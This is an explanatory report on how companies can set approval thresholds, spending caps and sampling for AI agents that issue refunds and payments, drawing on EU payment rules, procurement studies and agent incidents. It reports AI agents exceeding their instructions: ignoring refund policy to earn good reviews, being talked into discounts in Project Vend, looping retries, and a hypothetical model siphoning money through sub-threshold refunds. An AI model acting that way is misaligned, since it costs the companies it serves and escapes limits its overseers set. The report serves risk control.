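Executives who discussed the question in the trade press agree that large payments need human approval, but they do not define "large". In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, says that an AI system may prepare or start a payment request without having the authority to approve it. She would still require human approval, or several independent authorisations, for "higher-value or unusual transactions". Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of Aptitude Software, would in effect start with a threshold of zero, since he wants a person to approve every accounting entry that AI prepares before he considers giving it more autonomy.

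PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* (October 2026) summarises interviews with executives at Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c. Payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information all help determine when a person steps in. Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten told PYMNTS that supplier payments can still warrant review when they are large or involve unusual locations. All four companies sell payment services or software, so their executives have a commercial interest in how much customers automate.

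The formula supports their view that unusual payments deserve more scrutiny. If unfamiliar activity signals a higher error rate, the threshold for it should be lower. But none of these executives gives an amount in the published accounts or explains how a company should calculate one. They may have good reason to keep the amounts private, since a fraudster who knew the threshold could keep requests below it.

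A company that doesn't know whether an amount is reasonable can still use the formula to find the error rate at which that amount would break even, then check whether the agent is that accurate. In Zapier's survey, 60% of executives would let AI approve a budget item under $1,000. With the retailer's other invented figures unchanged, a $1,000 refund threshold would break even only if the agent were wrong about once in 150 requests.

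A company that has no record of its agent's mistakes could start from a limit it already sets for its staff. Suppose the retailer lets a new service employee refund up to $100 alone. Giving the agent the same limit amounts to assuming that it is wrong 6.7% of the time, which is a cautious start. The limit should change as evidence comes in, because the retailer chose it for people who work more slowly than the agent and make different mistakes. A software vendor's default limit is a weaker starting point. It would be the same for a jeweller and a kettle shop, and the vendor can't know what the buyer's reviewers cost or how much of its money the buyer recovers.

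The size of the staff can also determine the threshold. The Daily Upside reports that Garner Health, a company of nearly 750 people, has four employees in accounting and three in financial planning, and uses Claude for work from bank reconciliations to monthly closing. A team that small may not have time to review everything above the break-even amount. If the invented retailer could spare only 100 hours a month, it could review 1,500 refunds and should choose the largest. Its break-even amount would stay the same, so it would need more reviewers to cover the 500 it skipped.

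### European payment rules that tie amounts to fraud

European law specifies which payments can skip an identity check. Banks and other payment providers must normally verify a customer's identity using at least two of something she knows, something she has and something she is, such as a password and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, lists the exceptions. These rules concern the payer's identity, while an approver also has to judge whether the payment is right, but both require deciding which payments are small enough to let through.

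Article 18 lets a provider skip the check on an online payment if the payment is below a set amount, its software finds nothing suspicious, and its fraud rate is low enough. The set amount is higher for providers with lower fraud rates.

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for card payments | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
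| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider whose card fraud rate is 0.05% can exempt card payments of up to €250, but it would have to cut that rate to 0.01% to exempt payments of up to €500. Above €500, no provider can use the exemption, whatever its fraud rate.

The amounts move in the direction that the break-even formula predicts, but they don't follow it exactly. If nothing else changed, the formula would make the threshold inversely proportional to the fraud rate. For cards, starting from €100 at 0.13%, it would give about €217 at 0.06% and €1,300 at 0.01%. The regulation allows €250 and €500, which is close to the formula at the middle level and much stricter at the top. For transfers, the regulation is more lenient than the formula, allowing the same €250 and €500 where the formula would give only €150 and €300.

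The cost of a check also explains why these fraud rates would be a poor standard for refunds. At the 0.13% limit, the expected fraud on a €100 card payment is 13 cents, so an identity check is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. A tap on a phone plausibly does, but four minutes of an employee's time does not. The retailer's hypothetical error rate of 2% is about 15 times the highest rate in the table, but its $333 threshold can still be right because its reviews cost so much more.

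Article 19 of the regulation defines a provider's fraud rate as the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type, over 90 days. Fraud counts whether or not the provider recovers the money, so recovering more of it doesn't help a provider qualify for a higher amount. A retailer that copied this rule would set its threshold at $250 rather than $333. The threshold would be less precise, but the retailer would no longer have to estimate recoveries that may take months to arrive.

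The rate covers both checked and exempt payments. If a provider checks most payments, heavy fraud among the few exempt ones might barely raise the overall rate. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring providers to record fraud separately for each exemption at least once a quarter. A company with an AI agent should likewise record errors in unreviewed refunds separately, because the error rate among refunds that a person approved is a poor guide to the rate among those no one reviewed.

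A provider that exceeds its rate must report this to the authorities immediately. If it exceeds the rate for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for that band of amounts and may resume only after a quarter within the limit. An auditor must examine the method and the reported rates every year. None of the companies described so far has published a similar rule that would automatically reduce its AI agent's authority when the agent's mistakes increased.

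Articles 11 and 16 use fixed amounts instead, with running counters to stop small payments from adding up.

| Type of payment | Largest exempt payment | Limit on earlier payments since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Online | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |

If a customer makes a series of €30 online payments and the provider counts the total, the first four go through without a check because the earlier payments never add up to more than €100. Before the fifth, they add up to €120, so she has to prove her identity, and the counter returns to zero. A thief with her card details can steal about €120 before the check stops him.

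A retailer could keep a similar counter for each customer, so that after several small refunds, a reviewer would have to approve the next one, whatever its size. This would catch a customer who was exploiting the agent. But if the agent misread the returns policy and paid thousands of customers once each, no customer would reach the limit, so the retailer would also need to limit the agent's total refunds.

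The amounts in both tables may change because the European Union is replacing the law behind these rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee has approved the new Payment Services Regulation, and the full Parliament is due to vote around 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, in late 2028 at the earliest. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, report that the compromise text keeps the exemptions for low-value and low-risk payments, clarifies how they apply, and calls for the European Banking Authority to update the technical standards. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect those standards 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The fraud rates had not changed by September 2023,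 although the existing regulation required the authority to review them by March 2021.

### What happened around procurement thresholds

Governments have used thresholds for decades to decide which purchases need a full competitive procedure. Molander (2014), in *Public Procurement in the European Union*, calculated a break-even amount much like the one for refunds. He used the bids from a sample of Swedish central and local government purchases to estimate what each would have cost without formal competition, then compared the savings with the administrative cost. The average saving exceeded the average cost for purchases above €5,000 to €6,000. When he required a larger proportion of purchases to benefit, the threshold rose to between €20,000 and €25,000.

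The retailer faces the same choice of standard. At $333, reviews pay for themselves on average, although nearly all of them save nothing because 98% of the refunds are correct. That is acceptable to a company that cares about its total costs. A manager who expects most reviews to find something will mistakenly want a much higher threshold.

Companies are not alone in choosing amounts without a calculation. Molander's study found that European and national procurement rules relied only to a limited extent on analysis of gains and costs. The main European thresholds at the time were €200,000 for services and €5 million for construction.

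Molander's calculation treats the purchases as fixed, but officials who know where the threshold is can change what they buy. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which companies could bid on contracts below new thresholds. Construction and service contracts then clustered just below those thresholds, and goods contracts did so to a lesser degree. Economists call this bunching.

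In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2021) studied a US federal purchasing threshold that rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. Officials could use informal quotations for purchases below the threshold, but for those above it they generally had to write an evaluation plan, score the proposals, negotiate with the best bidders and deal with formal protests. Using records of federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, Carril found that contracts clustered just below $100,000 before the change and just below $150,000 after it.

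An official could produce such a spike by splitting one large purchase into several that each fall below the threshold. Carril found little sign of this. The spike looked the same among offices that had bought only once from a given supplier that year, and these offices could not have split a purchase into several contracts with that supplier. The number of contracts also rose after the threshold was raised. If splitting had been common, the number should have fallen, because officials would no longer have needed to divide their purchases. Officials seem mostly to have bought a little less to stay under the limit. Splitting may be more common elsewhere. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found officials both reducing the value of contracts and dividing them.

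Carril estimates that the higher threshold led to about 4,100 additional contracts a year and raised spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 by roughly 9%, or more than $500 million. He used changes in contracts far from either limit to project what would have happened if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. He found almost no effect when he applied the same method to years in which the threshold did not move, which makes the estimate more credible. About two-thirds of the growth above the old limit came from purchases that officials would not otherwise have made.

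Lighter rules did not produce worse contracts on the measures Carril had. Among contracts that newly qualified for the simple procedure, cost overruns fell by an average of about $2,800, or 32%, and delays fell by 5.7 days, or 7%. Some of this may reflect a different mix of purchases, although the results barely changed when he compared similar products bought by the same offices. Overruns and delays also don't show whether the original price was too high, and overpaying is one of the main things the rules exist to prevent.

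Carril therefore built a model that includes overpayment. He estimated that the full procedure cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract, and that officials who shared the government's aims handled more than 82% of purchases. From these figures he calculated that the best threshold for the government would be $345,000, more than twice the limit at the time. The exact amount depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning leads to the same conclusion as the refund formula, that the threshold should be high when checks are expensive and most of the people or agents making the decisions can be trusted.

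### What carries over to agents

The finding that applies most directly to agents is that people respond to a threshold once they know it. A customer who knows the retailer's $333 threshold can ask for just under that amount as partial compensation for a damaged sofa, or request refunds on three $300 chairs one at a time instead of together. To prevent this splitting, the gateway should add up all refunds on the same order before comparing the total with the threshold. The retailer should also keep the threshold in the gateway's settings and out of the agent's written instructions, because a customer may be able to get the model to reveal anything it has read.

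If dishonest customers do learn the threshold, the 2% error rate will no longer hold for refunds just below it. Suppose 10% of requests between $300 and $333 were wrong. Reviewing each one would save about $19 on average and cost $4, so the retailer should lower its threshold to $300. Those customers would then ask for $290. Repeatedly lowering the threshold is unlikely to solve the problem, and the retailer would do better to also send some refunds below the threshold to a reviewer.

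The gateway's log makes it easy to look for bunching, but a spike just under the threshold doesn't prove it. Many products cost $299, just as many federal contracts were for round amounts. Carril's comparison works here too. If the retailer moves its threshold from $333 to $400 and the spike moves with it, somebody probably knows the limit. If the spike stays at $299, it probably comes from the prices.

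The increase in federal purchases suggests that raising a threshold can increase the number of transactions. A higher limit would save the retailer's reviewers time, but it might also push refunds above the current 20,000 a month, because some customers may now be giving up while they wait for approval. Many of them would be owed the money, so the extra refunds would not all be waste, but they would still put the retailer over budget if it had planned for only 20,000.

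Carril's finding about contract performance applies less well to refund agents. The full federal procedure changes how an official chooses a supplier and limits her judgement throughout the purchase, whereas a refund reviewer only approves or rejects a finished proposal. There is little reason to expect that removing this review would make the agent's refunds more accurate, so the procurement studies aren't good evidence that a company's agent will do better with less oversight.

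## How often small permitted actions cause harm

The invented retailer sets its threshold at $333, which leaves 18,000 refunds a month to its agent. These refunds average $60, and 2% go to customers who are owed nothing. The retailer recovers a quarter of that money, so it loses 18,000 × $60 × 0.02 × 0.75, or $16,200 a month. It would lose $18,000 on the 2,000 large refunds if nobody checked them, but reviewers stop four-fifths of the wrong ones, which reduces the loss to $3,600.

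| Invented monthly figures | Small refunds, no review | Large refunds, reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 360 | 8 |
| Residual loss | $16,200 | $3,600 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $8,000 |
| Residual loss per 1,000 refunds | $900 | $1,800 |

The small refunds make up 82% of the residual loss, but reviewing them all would cost more than five times what it saved, so leaving them unreviewed can be the right decision.

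That decision depends on the error rate staying near 2%. Reviewing every small refund would break even only if 11% of them were wrong, and at that rate the retailer would be losing $90,000 a month to wrong refunds. A company therefore needs to know what could push the error rate that high and whether anyone would notice the increase.

### Four routes to harm

Small permitted actions most commonly cause harm through independent errors. The agent misunderstands one customer's message, for example, and later picks the wrong item from another customer's order. Because the errors are unrelated, their total varies little from month to month. With only random variation, the retailer would usually have between about 320 and 400 wrong small refunds a month and lose between about $14,500 and $18,000. It can budget for that loss, as shops budget for breakages.

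An agent following a wrong rule, by contrast, makes the same mistake every time the rule applies. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, but the agent keeps applying the old one. If 1,000 customers a month return small items between days 31 and 60, the agent refunds them all, and the retailer loses another $45,000 a month until somebody corrects the instructions.

Customers can also learn which requests the agent grants. Suppose someone discovers that it refunds any item described as broken, without asking for a photograph, and posts this online. If 500 people then lie to get a $60 refund, the retailer loses about $30,000, since they are unlikely to return the money. This can happen without any change in the agent's behavior.

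Finally, several agents can react to the same trigger. For example, a courier's tracking system might wrongly mark 800 parcels as lost. The refund agent then repays the customers, and the delivery agent sends them replacements. Both agents follow their instructions, but the retailer pays for both the refunds and the replacements because of the courier's error.

In each of these cases, the gateway receives a request for $60, compares it with the $333 threshold and passes it on. The amount doesn't show whether the customer is the first or the thousandth to benefit from the same mistake. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check whether many refunds share a reason, a type of customer or an hour of the day. Lowering the threshold would help only if it fell below $60, and reviewers would then have to read a large share of all requests.

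### One mistake repeated

The best-measured case comes from older automation. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, produced millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Knight with failing to control its systems, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a missing counter.

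Knight's router sent each customer's order to the market in smaller pieces and had to count the shares already traded to stop at the right point. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, once relied on such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005, but left the rest of the feature in place and did not retest it. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When orders arrived with the switch on, the missed server ran the old code, which no longer counted shares and so never stopped sending pieces.

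The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The average trade was for roughly 100 shares and lost about $115, so almost any one of them would have looked routine. Knight had a check that kept the prices of individual orders within 9.5% of the market. It did not cover these 212 orders, and even if it had, it would have let faulty orders through as long as prices moved by less than 9.5%.

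No limit on the total could stop Knight's router. The unwanted shares gathered in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to the flow of orders. Senior staff watched the account grow on a monitor that did not display the limit. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails naming the Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When it announced the charges, the SEC said Knight's assessment of its controls had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering that the router might malfunction.

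The retailer's agent would lose money far more slowly than Knight did. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas the agent pays about 28 refunds an hour, or 21 in 45 minutes, and only when customers ask. The danger for the retailer is that a wrong rule could run for months because it costs so little each day. An agent that decides for itself when to act is closer to Knight's router. The Korean outlet Digital Today describes a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

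Repetition is also the most common pattern in a catalogue of overspending by AI agents. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects and confirmed 63 incidents between 2023 and April 2026 in which agents overspent on calls to language models. He also kept 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing spending limit. Of all 110 entries, 27 involved retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a call that failed or returned something unusable, at a few cents a time, until someone stops it. The largest reported loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding tool spent $235 in four days.

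Two people who sorted the entries independently agreed well on whether each was an incident, a feature request or something else (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed only moderately on the mechanism (0.44), so the count of retry loops is approximate. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but this is limited evidence that such prevention is uncommon, because people rarely file fault reports about losses that didn't happen.

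None of Khan's incidents involved refunds, but a retry is more expensive when the repeated call is a payment. An opinion piece in ITWeb gives the example of a payment request that times out. If the first payment went through, an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice. Each payment, including any further repeats, would be below the retailer's threshold.

### Customers who learn what an agent grants

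The fullest account of customers wearing down an agent comes from Project Vend, run by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. They let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers for about a month in early 2025. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

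According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes over Slack. Other employees then used the codes to lower prices the agent had already quoted them. The agent also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers. When that employee questioned the discount, the agent announced that it would stop issuing codes, but it resumed within days.

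Two of the four routes led to losses in the same shop. The employee discount was a wrong rule that applied to nearly everyone, and the codes went to people who had learned they could get them by asking. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which the agent sold for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking its costs. A rule that required approval only for discounts would not have covered those sales.

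In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and let the shopkeeper agent see what each item had cost. It also added a second agent as chief executive, which told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all of the revenue where a discount would have given up only part, so the fall in discounts alone overstates the improvement.

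The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many. Anthropic doesn't think enough of the requests were reasonable to justify approving almost nine in ten. It notes that the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, since the two ran on the same model, and suggests that the shop began to make money in spite of the chief executive.

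The shop made a profit in most later weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also says that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, so part of the improvement came from the customers. Customers of an ordinary retailer have less reason to stop haggling, because they keep the money they save.

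Project Vend is good evidence that customers can find and exploit an agent's generosity, and that the loss can move from one kind of concession to another. It is poor evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because the customers were trying to break the agent and the sums were small. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. Anthropic reports how the number of refunds changed, but not what share of sales ended in an undeserved refund.

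### Several agents acting at once

Some of Khan's incidents arose when one agent handed parts of a task to several others. Agents that share a budget can then overspend it because of timing. Suppose $100 remains and five agents each try to spend $60. If all five read the balance before any of them deducts its share, each purchase passes the check and together they spend $300.

Khan reproduced this fault in an experiment. When agents could read the shared budget at the same moment, they overspent in all 30 runs. In three versions that prevented this, including one that made the agents take turns accessing the balance, they never overspent in 30 runs of each version. The experiment shows that a budget that works for one agent can fail for several, but not how often companies run agents this way.

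Taking turns would not help when agents make the same mistake. If the courier's system marks 800 delivered parcels as lost, the refund agent and the delivery agent will both act on the error, however carefully they share a budget. Agents built on the same model may also misread a message in the same way. Anthropic raised this concern after the first phase of Project Vend, and the chief executive's leniency in the second phase was a small example of it. There is little other public evidence of harm arising this way.

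### Small amounts and wrong aims

A threshold is based on the size of an action, not its purpose. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to resolve complaints quickly. Paying the customer is usually the quickest way to end a complaint, so an agent that follows this instruction too literally will refund customers who needed only an explanation or a replacement part. Each refund is small and permitted, and the agent's record on complaints looks excellent.

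According to Digital Today, Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president responsible for software cybersecurity, said that a customer service agent had ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises a CNBC article by Barbara Booth, adds that the agent did this to get positive reviews. Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates the CNBC article to 1 March 2026.

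All three are retellings, and Viswesan was describing the case to a journalist. No account from the company that ran the agent has come to light, nor has a count of the refunds or their total value. The story is plausible because an agent that treats good reviews as its goal will find that refunds produce them. Until someone publishes the records, the case illustrates how an agent could go wrong but can't be counted as a measured loss.

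A model deliberately working against the company could exploit the same weakness. In a hypothetical case, it could move money to an accomplice by requesting a $300 refund every hour. Even if the gateway enforced its rule correctly throughout, the refunds would add up to $216,000 in a 30-day month, because the threshold limits each payment but not the total.

The amount of money can also be a poor measure of the harm to the customer. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* reports that in August 2026 Colleen McCarthy asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her flight to Los Angeles and keep her flight home. The assistant confirmed that the flight home was still booked. The refund record she posted shows that Delta had cancelled both flights and returned $11.20 in taxes and 32,400 air miles. She said Delta then wanted nearly twice as much for the flight home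 alone.

Almost any threshold would let through a refund of $11.20. The loss came from the cancellation, which Delta should have graded separately from the refund that followed. The evidence is one passenger's account, though her refund record supports it. The article also describes a human agent at Delta who accidentally voided a passenger's whole ticket years earlier, so the fair test of the assistant is whether it makes this mistake more often than employees do.

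### What the public record can and cannot count

There is no sound public estimate of how often small permitted actions cause harm when AI agents do ordinary business. An estimate would require a count of the harmful actions and a count of all small permitted actions, and none of these sources has both.

Khan counted incidents but doesn't know how many agent runs went without trouble. He also chose projects partly because their users had reported budget problems, and he says the catalogue can't show how common such problems are. As a check, he took 20 popular projects without filtering for budget problems, collected 3,461 reports and read 186 of them. He found relevant reports in 12 of the 20 projects. The problem is therefore probably widespread among projects, but this check counts a project with one overrun in a million runs the same as a project with one every day. The catalogue contains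 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but Khan doesn't treat the rise as a trend because many more people were using agents by the end.

The SEC's figures for Knight are far more precise, but they cover a single morning and give no rate for ordinary days. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls provides a total number of actions, which the incident reports lack, and classifies the calls by apparent risk, but it doesn't show which ones caused a loss.

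Refund stories offer even less evidence. *When agents fail case study*, a post on the blog binarybourbon (2025), describes a customer service system that approved 8,432 refunds outside the company's guidelines. The company honoured them all, apologised and offered every customer a 20% discount. It also invited anyone who thought their refund was a mistake to reverse it, and 127 customers did. If this is accurate, only 1.5% of customers gave the money back. Reviewing all 8,432 cases by hand instead would have cost about $34,000, at the story's figure of $4 each. But nobody has verified the story, and it may have been written as an illustration, so neither the 1.5% nor the review cost should go into a company's estimates.

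The best-documented refund-policy error is also one of the smallest. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. A Canadian tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, about $570. The ruling covers only one instance of the error and doesn't show how many other passengers received the same answer or how many of them gave up when the airline refused to pay.

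Moffatt's case became known because he was underpaid and complained, but a customer who receives $60 too much has no reason to complain. News outlets also favour large or strange events, such as the loss of PocketOS's database. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* describes a British shop owner's Reddit post, which said a customer had persuaded his chatbot to raise a discount from 25% to 80% and had placed an order worth more than £8,000. The invented retailer loses more than that every month on its small refunds, but 360 separate overpayments of $60 would not make a news story.

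Few people would report a small error, so the public cases overstate the share of harm that comes from single dramatic failures. They provide almost no evidence about independent errors and can't be used to argue that small errors are rare. They also don't show that agents are less reliable than employees, since nobody has counted employees' mistakes in the same way.

### Measuring the loss in each tier

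A company can find out its own rate even though no public one exists. The figure to keep is the residual loss per 1,000 actions, calculated separately for each tier:

loss rate = (money lost to wrong actions − money recovered) ÷ actions completed × 1,000

The count of actions should include the correct ones, and the loss should include wrong payments that the company decided were too small to pursue. Somebody has to check refunds the agent has already paid, because complaints will reveal few of the wrong ones. Each loss should be counted in the month the agent acted, even if the company discovers it later. The figures for recent months will therefore change as employees find more errors and customers return money.

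The invented retailer loses $900 per 1,000 small refunds and $1,800 per 1,000 large ones, but it loses more than four times as much in total on the small ones. A manager who saw only the rates might concentrate on the large refunds. The rate helps a manager judge whether a tier is getting better or worse, and the monthly total shows how much money the tier loses.

An annual average can hide a month in which an agent applied a wrong rule. In the earlier example, the agent misreads a new returns policy after eleven good months. The loss rate for small refunds would be $225 in each good month and $8,325 in the bad one, but the average for the year would be $900, which would not stand out. If the retailer knew the outcome of every refund, independent errors would rarely change the monthly rate by more than about a tenth, so a larger increase would suggest a wrong rule, a new group of customers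 or a shared trigger.

In practice the retailer will check only some of its refunds, which makes the rate less certain. If it checked 1,000 small refunds in a month, it would expect to find 20 wrong ones, but it could easily find anywhere from 11 to 29 by chance. Its estimate of the loss rate could therefore range from about $500 to $1,300 even if the agent hadn't changed.

The company should also record how many of every 1,000 actions are wrong, regardless of what they cost the company. If McCarthy had paid nearly double for a new flight home, Delta would have earned money from its assistant's mistake, and a measure based only on the airline's losses would have counted it as a gain.

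## Limiting and sampling the small actions

The $333 threshold limits the size of each refund the retailer's agent can pay without approval, but not the number of refunds. Limits on their number and total value can stop a sudden surge. A slow rise in mistakes would stay below any limit loose enough for ordinary business, so somebody has to review a sample of the refunds to find it.

### Limits on numbers and totals

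A count limit restricts how many actions an agent may take in a period, and a cumulative cap restricts their total amount. Payment cards commonly have both. Cross River's *Velocity controls* describes card settings that combine a maximum number of transactions with spending limits for periods from a day to the life of the card. The retailer could set similar limits for its agents, such as these invented examples.

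| Invented limit | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 900 small refunds a day | A fault that keeps repeating payments | 900 refunds of $333 each, almost $300,000 |
| $333 per customer in 30 days | A customer who keeps asking | A mistake that benefits thousands of customers once each |
| $45,000 a day in small refunds | A flood of refunds | A second agent sending replacements for the same orders |
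| One daily total for all agents | Several agents reacting to one false report | A slow rise in errors |

A count limit is most useful when it is narrow. For example, a limit of one refund per item stops the double payment that can follow a timeout, while a limit of 900 refunds a day would let about 300 duplicates through on an average day.

Once a customer's total refunds pass the $333 limit, the gateway can send her next request to a reviewer instead of refusing it, much as the running counters in European payment rules trigger an identity check.

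Limits also have to keep applying when the card or agent changes. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a limit on a cardholder covers all her cards, and a limit on one card also covers the cards it replaced. Otherwise, she could get a fresh allowance by reporting a card lost. Likewise, if the retailer restarts its agent at noon or moves it to a newer model, the morning's total should still count toward the limit.

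Company-wide limits existed before AI agents. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. Brokers must apply these controls before each trade, according to one broker's summary, Matrix Executions' *SEC Rule 15c3-5*. The rule already applied to Knight Capital in 2012, but Knight had not connected its $2 million limit to the flow of orders.

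### When a cap resets, lags or switches off

Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC. If the retailer's $45,000 cap worked the same way, a faulty agent could pay out $45,000 just before midnight and another $45,000 just after. A rolling cap, which counts the previous 24 hours, prevents this but still lets the agent spend the whole amount at once. Wang's *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, uses rolling daily and weekly budgets, and Wang acknowledges that a burst of payments could use up the rest of the day's budget within seconds. Adding a smaller hourly cap would give staff more time to react.

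Stripe also warns that its running totals can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds. The retailer's agent pays about 28 refunds an hour, so it would usually pay none in that time, but Knight's router would have made about 45,000 trades.

A cap can also stop working without anyone noticing, because on most days no spending reaches it. Equals Money (2026), a payments company, reported that from 8 January, suspending a card had switched off its spending limits. The company fixed the fault and said it was checking whether anyone had overspent on those cards. The retailer should occasionally send its gateway a test request that the cap ought to block.

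### Totals that no single check sees

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes how a company can check every step correctly and still break its own rules. In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and no more than $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each one passes the $100 check, but they total $270, and the company has no check for the daily limit. The fix is to keep a running total of the day's purchases and check it against the $250 limit.

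In another example, an insurer requires a manager to see any application with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the application passes the check. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but the insurer doesn't run the check again and issues a quote automatically. Running the check again on the final total before issuing the quote would fix this.

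Moving the check to the end would be enough if the insurer limited only one figure. Kurady and colleagues point out that a process may limit several figures that become final at different times, so no single check can be late enough for all of them and early enough to be useful. With Stripe's card limits, a tip or fee that arrives after a purchase can similarly push spending over the limit. The retailer would have a similar gap if its gateway passed a $320 refund and another system then added $25 for return postage. To prevent this, the gateway has to check the amount in the call that moves the money.

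Records can also change before a check or a reviewer sees them. In a third example, an application has four problems, and the insurer requires escalation at three. Successive steps correct an address, remove a duplicate and dismiss a small discrepancy. Each step has a reasonable explanation, but the final check counts only one problem. In a fourth example, a chain of summaries drops four of the five facts that matter before an underwriter reads the file and approves it. In both cases, the fix is to go back to the original documents.

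All four examples are constructed, and the paper includes no experiment measuring how often such failures happen. Three of its four authors give email addresses at Runctrl, apparently a vendor of controls for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing checks are inadequate. Their central argument doesn't depend on an experiment, because a check that receives only one $90 purchase has no information about the other two. The case for their full solution is weaker. That solution records every step of a process and recalculates the important figures from the original data, which is far more than a retailer needs to keep a daily total.

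Even that solution can produce a wrong total. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that if one customer uses several accounts or aliases, the software may be unable to identify which payments to add together. The retailer's limit per customer has the same weakness.

### A shared account that reserves money first

To keep several agents from spending the same money at once, the software has to check the balance and reserve the amount in one step, before the payment. Wang's design does this, and it cancels the reservation only if the payment is never signed. If an agent delegates a purchase to a helper, the amount counts against both agents' budgets, so an agent cannot get more money by creating helpers.

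A company with one agent needs only a simple budget check. In a test by Khan, a four-line counter kept a single agent within its budget in all 30 runs. Deciding how much to reserve may be harder. A refund request includes its amount, but nobody knows the exact cost of a call to a language model until the call finishes. Khan's cautious default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so most of the reserved money went unused.

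In *The Irreversibility Budget*, a study from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a shared account for a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent bought supplies for one product line and could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, with a limit on how often it bought. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. Since it could recover about 75% of a purchase's value on average, it reached that limit at roughly $1 million of purchases.

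Each run of the simulation had 1,000 time steps. In a normal step, each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, typically for about $15,000. For 50 steps, a warning of rising prices increased the chance to 5%. On average, the agents would propose about 24 purchases during the normal steps and 125 during the warning.

Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times with only the limits on individual purchases and agents. The company exceeded its tolerance in every run, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared account, it stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs.

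The account charged each purchase 52% of its value, a cautious estimate of the loss it might cause. The actual loss would be smaller 95% of the time. Once the charges reached $250,000, the account blocked further purchases. Since the average loss was only 25% of a purchase's value, the expected loss from a full account was about $120,000, a little under half the tolerance. Splitting a purchase did not avoid the limit, because the parts together used as much of the account as the whole.

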